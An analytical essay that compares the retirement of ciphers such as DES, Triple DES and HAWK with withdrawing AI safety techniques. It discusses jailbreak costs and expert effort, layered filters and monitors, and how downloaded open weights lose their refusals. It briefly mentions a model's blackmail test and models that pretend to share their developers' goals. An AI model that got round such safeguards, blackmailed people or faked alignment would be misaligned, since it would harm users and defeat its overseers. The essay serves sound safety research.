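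Bruce Schneier was more hopeful in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from May 2020 that he reposted in February 2023. Machine learning security reminded him of code-breaking research in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and defences were broken soon after publication, until the science matured. He added that the analogy is limited because machine learning has much weaker mathematical foundations and was still "a sloppy misunderstood mess". In slides from 2019, Carlini said the field was less like cryptography in the 1990s than like cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave the subject its mathematical theory in the 1940s.

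Carlini's date fits better. By the 1990s cryptographers could say what it meant to break DES and what it would cost, so Wiener could price a key-search machine in 1993. AI researchers have not reached that stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both human experts and automated attacks can consistently get around the safeguards of leading AI systems. Schneier expected the science to take years, so his forecast may still come true.

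*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, 2025) explains why defences are harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. A defence that used the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score however many harmful answers it let through. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type, and in early 2025 people still found better attacks than automatic searches did. Companies also update their models without saying so, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

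Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones in the average case, but they say the worst case has barely improved.

Later work has measured the improvement by the effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. AISI has still found one in every system it has tested.

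FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead measures the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models against the same widely available techniques (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one would cost at least $14,000.

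A low figure proves that a safeguard is weak, but a high one shows only that a particular search failed. Timm and colleagues likewise say that a model that fails their proposed minimum standard lacks state-of-the-art protection, but one that passes may still be insecure. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, for example, yet The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts developed one for cyber misuse in six hours. The two teams may have tested different safeguards, because OpenAI made several updates after AISI's discovery. But Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks are often stronger.

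AISI's 40-fold increase in effort equals about five bits of cipher strength, but the conversion is misleading because the two numbers measure different work. A cipher's strength is the work needed to carry out the best known attack, which the attacker must repeat for each new key. Expert hours measure the work of discovering an attack. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

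A safeguard's strength also changes with the model, whereas DES was essentially the same cipher when NIST withdrew it as when it was issued. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the number stayed similar or rose in the other four areas. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. A list of statuses like NIST's would therefore need an entry for each combination of technique, model and kind of misuse, and someone would have to revise it with every model release.

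*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could base a decision about safeguards on the effort needed to defeat them. Testers record how long they take to obtain a given number of forbidden answers. Specialists estimate how much time real attackers would spend, and a calculation combines the two to give the model's expected contribution to damage. A developer could set an acceptable level in advance, much as NIST set a minimum of 112 bits of security. The result depends heavily on the specialists' guesses. By the paper's own account, some of its assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them cautious.

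Cryptographers' numbers are also estimates, and they can turn out to be far too high. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the company's model found on HAWK, a digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of breaking it from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. Withdrawal was easy because nobody had deployed HAWK, and it helped that the designers could confirm how much strength it had lost. AI developers can't yet make a comparable calculation when someone publishes a jailbreak.

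### Withdrawing a technique that has no successor

AES was almost 15 years old when Bhargavan and Leurent demonstrated the Sweet32 attack. Anyone who told people to stop using Triple DES could therefore name a replacement, and most of those people already had it. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green writes that the version of AES in use has withstood every significant attempt to break it since 2001, including extensive secret testing by the NSA.

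AI developers have no equivalent of AES. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini wrote that cryptographers had needed less than six years to arrive at a cipher that was "basically perfect", while after more than six years machine-learning researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls training a model against a variety of known attacks "a standard but flawed defense".

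If a developer removes a flawed technique without replacing it, the model usually becomes less safe. Being better than nothing is a good reason to keep a technique when no alternative exists, but web server operators used to give that reason for keeping weak encryption even when their servers also supported AES.

A developer can still withdraw a technique in this situation by leaving it running but no longer citing it as a reason why a model is safe enough to release. The developer then has to find another reason, restrict what the model may do, or delay the release. NIST's statuses cover whether people may use a method, but for AI it would often be more useful to specify what people may conclude from using it.

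The end of single DES is a closer precedent than the end of Triple DES, because NIST gave up on DES for many uses more than two years before AES was ready. Tripling worked as a stopgap because cryptographers knew exactly what to fix, which was the short key. Developers rarely understand a failure of safety training that well. For example, when Anthropic trained a model on cases resembling its blackmail test, the model improved on the test but not in a broad audit.

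A new technique may also look better than an old one only because fewer people have attacked it. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies to AI an old warning from cryptography that anyone can invent a cipher they cannot break themselves, and that only years of failed attacks by the best experts show that it is any good. New methods have often failed this test in NIST's search for ones that resist quantum computers. Besides HAWK, the candidates included SIKE, which passed NIST's early rounds and then fell in 2022 to an attack that took an hour of computing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. A developer who replaces a technique with known limits with an unfamiliar one may therefore lose protection. NIST and EFF had this risk in mind in 1999 when they preferred Triple DES to newer ciphers.

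The successor might also be a different kind of system. Williams-King and colleagues compare safety training to the defences that programmers spent decades adding to C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker take over a program. Attackers kept getting past these defences, and the lasting remedy was to switch to languages that prevent such mistakes. Williams-King and colleagues want researchers to take the same approach with AI and design it for safety from the start.

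Such a change would probably mean accepting less capable models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss one proposal, Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. They expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to avoid it. AES had no such drawback. It was faster than Triple DES and would have attracted many users even if Triple DES had been perfectly secure.

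### Layers that fail together

Developers who have no replacement for a safety technique usually add other safeguards to it. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add further monitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this approach, known as defence in depth, a core principle of risk management. AISI found that the best-protected systems improved after companies had added such layers. Timm and colleagues recommend adding more layers and compare the result to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine.

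Keeping a weak AI safeguard is easier to justify than keeping a weak cipher. As long as a server accepted Triple DES, a connection might use it instead of AES. AI safeguards work one after another, and a dangerous answer has to get past all of them. A mediocre filter behind a good one can block answers that the good one misses, and it does no harm unless it blocks legitimate requests, costs too much or makes people overconfident.

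How much it adds depends on whether the two filters miss the same things. Suppose that each misses 10% of dangerous requests. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Share that gets past both |
|---|---|
| 10% (the filters fail independently) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
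| 100% (the filters fail together) | 10% |

If the two filters always miss the same requests, the second one is useless. Testing them separately would not reveal this, because each would still miss 10%, so someone has to test them together. Even that test may be too optimistic if it uses a fixed set of requests, because a real attacker looks for requests that get past every layer.

Dung and Mai think many AI safety techniques share causes of failure. In their example, ten techniques each fail with a probability of 10%. All ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if the failures all have the same cause.

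They then examined seven techniques for making AI safe and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The conditions include a model that pretends to share its developers' goals and a sudden jump in ability. RLHF is vulnerable to five of the seven, as are two related methods, one in which an AI system does the rating and another in which a weaker system trains a stronger one. These methods are easy to add to companies' existing ways of building models, so they are the ones developers are most likely to combine.

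Triple DES is a good example of the same problem because it is three layers of one cipher. The extra layers made the keys harder to find, but all three had the same small block. The payment industry's advice to encrypt data with AES before sending it over a Triple DES connection was sounder because AES has a larger block.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They reasoned about whether a condition could defeat a technique and did not measure how often techniques fail together. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training. Their objection is therefore stronger against a developer who counts several similar kinds of training as separate layers than against one who combines training with monitors.

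Dung and Mai's analysis can also help developers choose which techniques to layer. Two of the seven, debate and representation engineering, complement each other well. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, is vulnerable to a model that pretends, but it avoids most of the conditions that could make debate fail. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model that used debate, so it is unclear whether the pair would work in practice. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. Having a tested reserve would make it much easier to withdraw a technique later, just as Triple DES was easier to retire because most computers already had AES.

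However, layering defences makes their strength harder to measure. Rando and colleagues warn that as companies combine more undisclosed defences, outsiders can no longer test them rigorously, so people may gain some protection but no longer understand how much they have.

Barak argues for keeping imperfect layers because they can help detect attacks, a reason that has no counterpart in encryption. An eavesdropper who has recorded encrypted traffic can work on it unnoticed, but someone attacking a model on a company's servers has to keep sending it requests, and each request is another chance for a monitor to detect the attack. A monitor too unreliable to block requests may still be reliable enough to prompt an investigation. Barak therefore considers detection more important than prevention for truly dangerous uses, although he acknowledges that monitoring conflicts with users' privacy.

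### Copies that nobody can recall

Retiring a cipher does not protect traffic that eavesdroppers have already copied. According to AI Frontiers, many people believe that intelligence agencies are storing traffic to decrypt once they have quantum computers.

Released model weights create a similar problem. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. AISI explains that people can then easily remove the model's trained refusals and disable any separate monitors. If someone later discovers a weakness, the developer cannot repair the downloaded copies, because other people are running them.

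When a cipher is broken, recorded traffic exposes a fixed set of secrets, many of which lose their value as people change passwords and plans go out of date. But a released model whose safeguard fails can answer new requests from new users for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The model becomes less exceptional as better ones appear, and defenders have time to prepare for its misuse, but withdrawing the safeguard from later versions does not affect the copies already in circulation.

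NIST's draft advice is to treat old Triple DES files as if they were unencrypted. The equivalent for open weights would be to make release decisions as if the model had no safeguards. AISI mentions one possible exception, leaving harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Early evidence suggests this can work, but AISI considers it unclear how precise and effective it is in practice.

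A model that runs only on a company's own servers is much easier to recall than a cipher ever was. The company can change a filter for every user at once or switch the model off, as happened when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Nobody could have done this to Triple DES, because people had built it into desk phones, payment terminals and servers all over the world.

The difference matters for how much notice a withdrawal needs. NIST gave users four years and nine months after its final rules on Triple DES. AI developers release new models within months. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Suppose a developer found a flaw in the safeguards of its best closed model and gave the same 57 months' notice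 as NIST. If the gap stayed at seven months, people could download a model with similar cyber abilities for the last 50 months of that period.

A safeguard on a closed model therefore mainly gives governments and defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". If the safeguard fails in the first month, they lose nearly all of that time, so a slow replacement may arrive when little of the buffer remains.

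Withdrawing a method does not in itself require years of notice. Microsoft disabled Triple DES in its online office service four months after ending support, because it controlled the servers. AI companies have the same control over their hosted models, and so far they have usually given outside users of their safety tools less than a year's notice. Triple DES had a long notice period because so many devices and organisations depended on it.

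Cryptographers may also have to work faster. The AI model that weakened HAWK needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. Green expects ciphers such as AES to hold up fairly well, because their designers deliberately made them messy. He is less sure about the methods that let strangers agree on keys or sign documents, since these depend on a few neat mathematical problems that too few people have studied. If AI finds a serious flaw in a method of this kind that is already in use, cryptographers may have far less time to replace it than they had with Triple DES.
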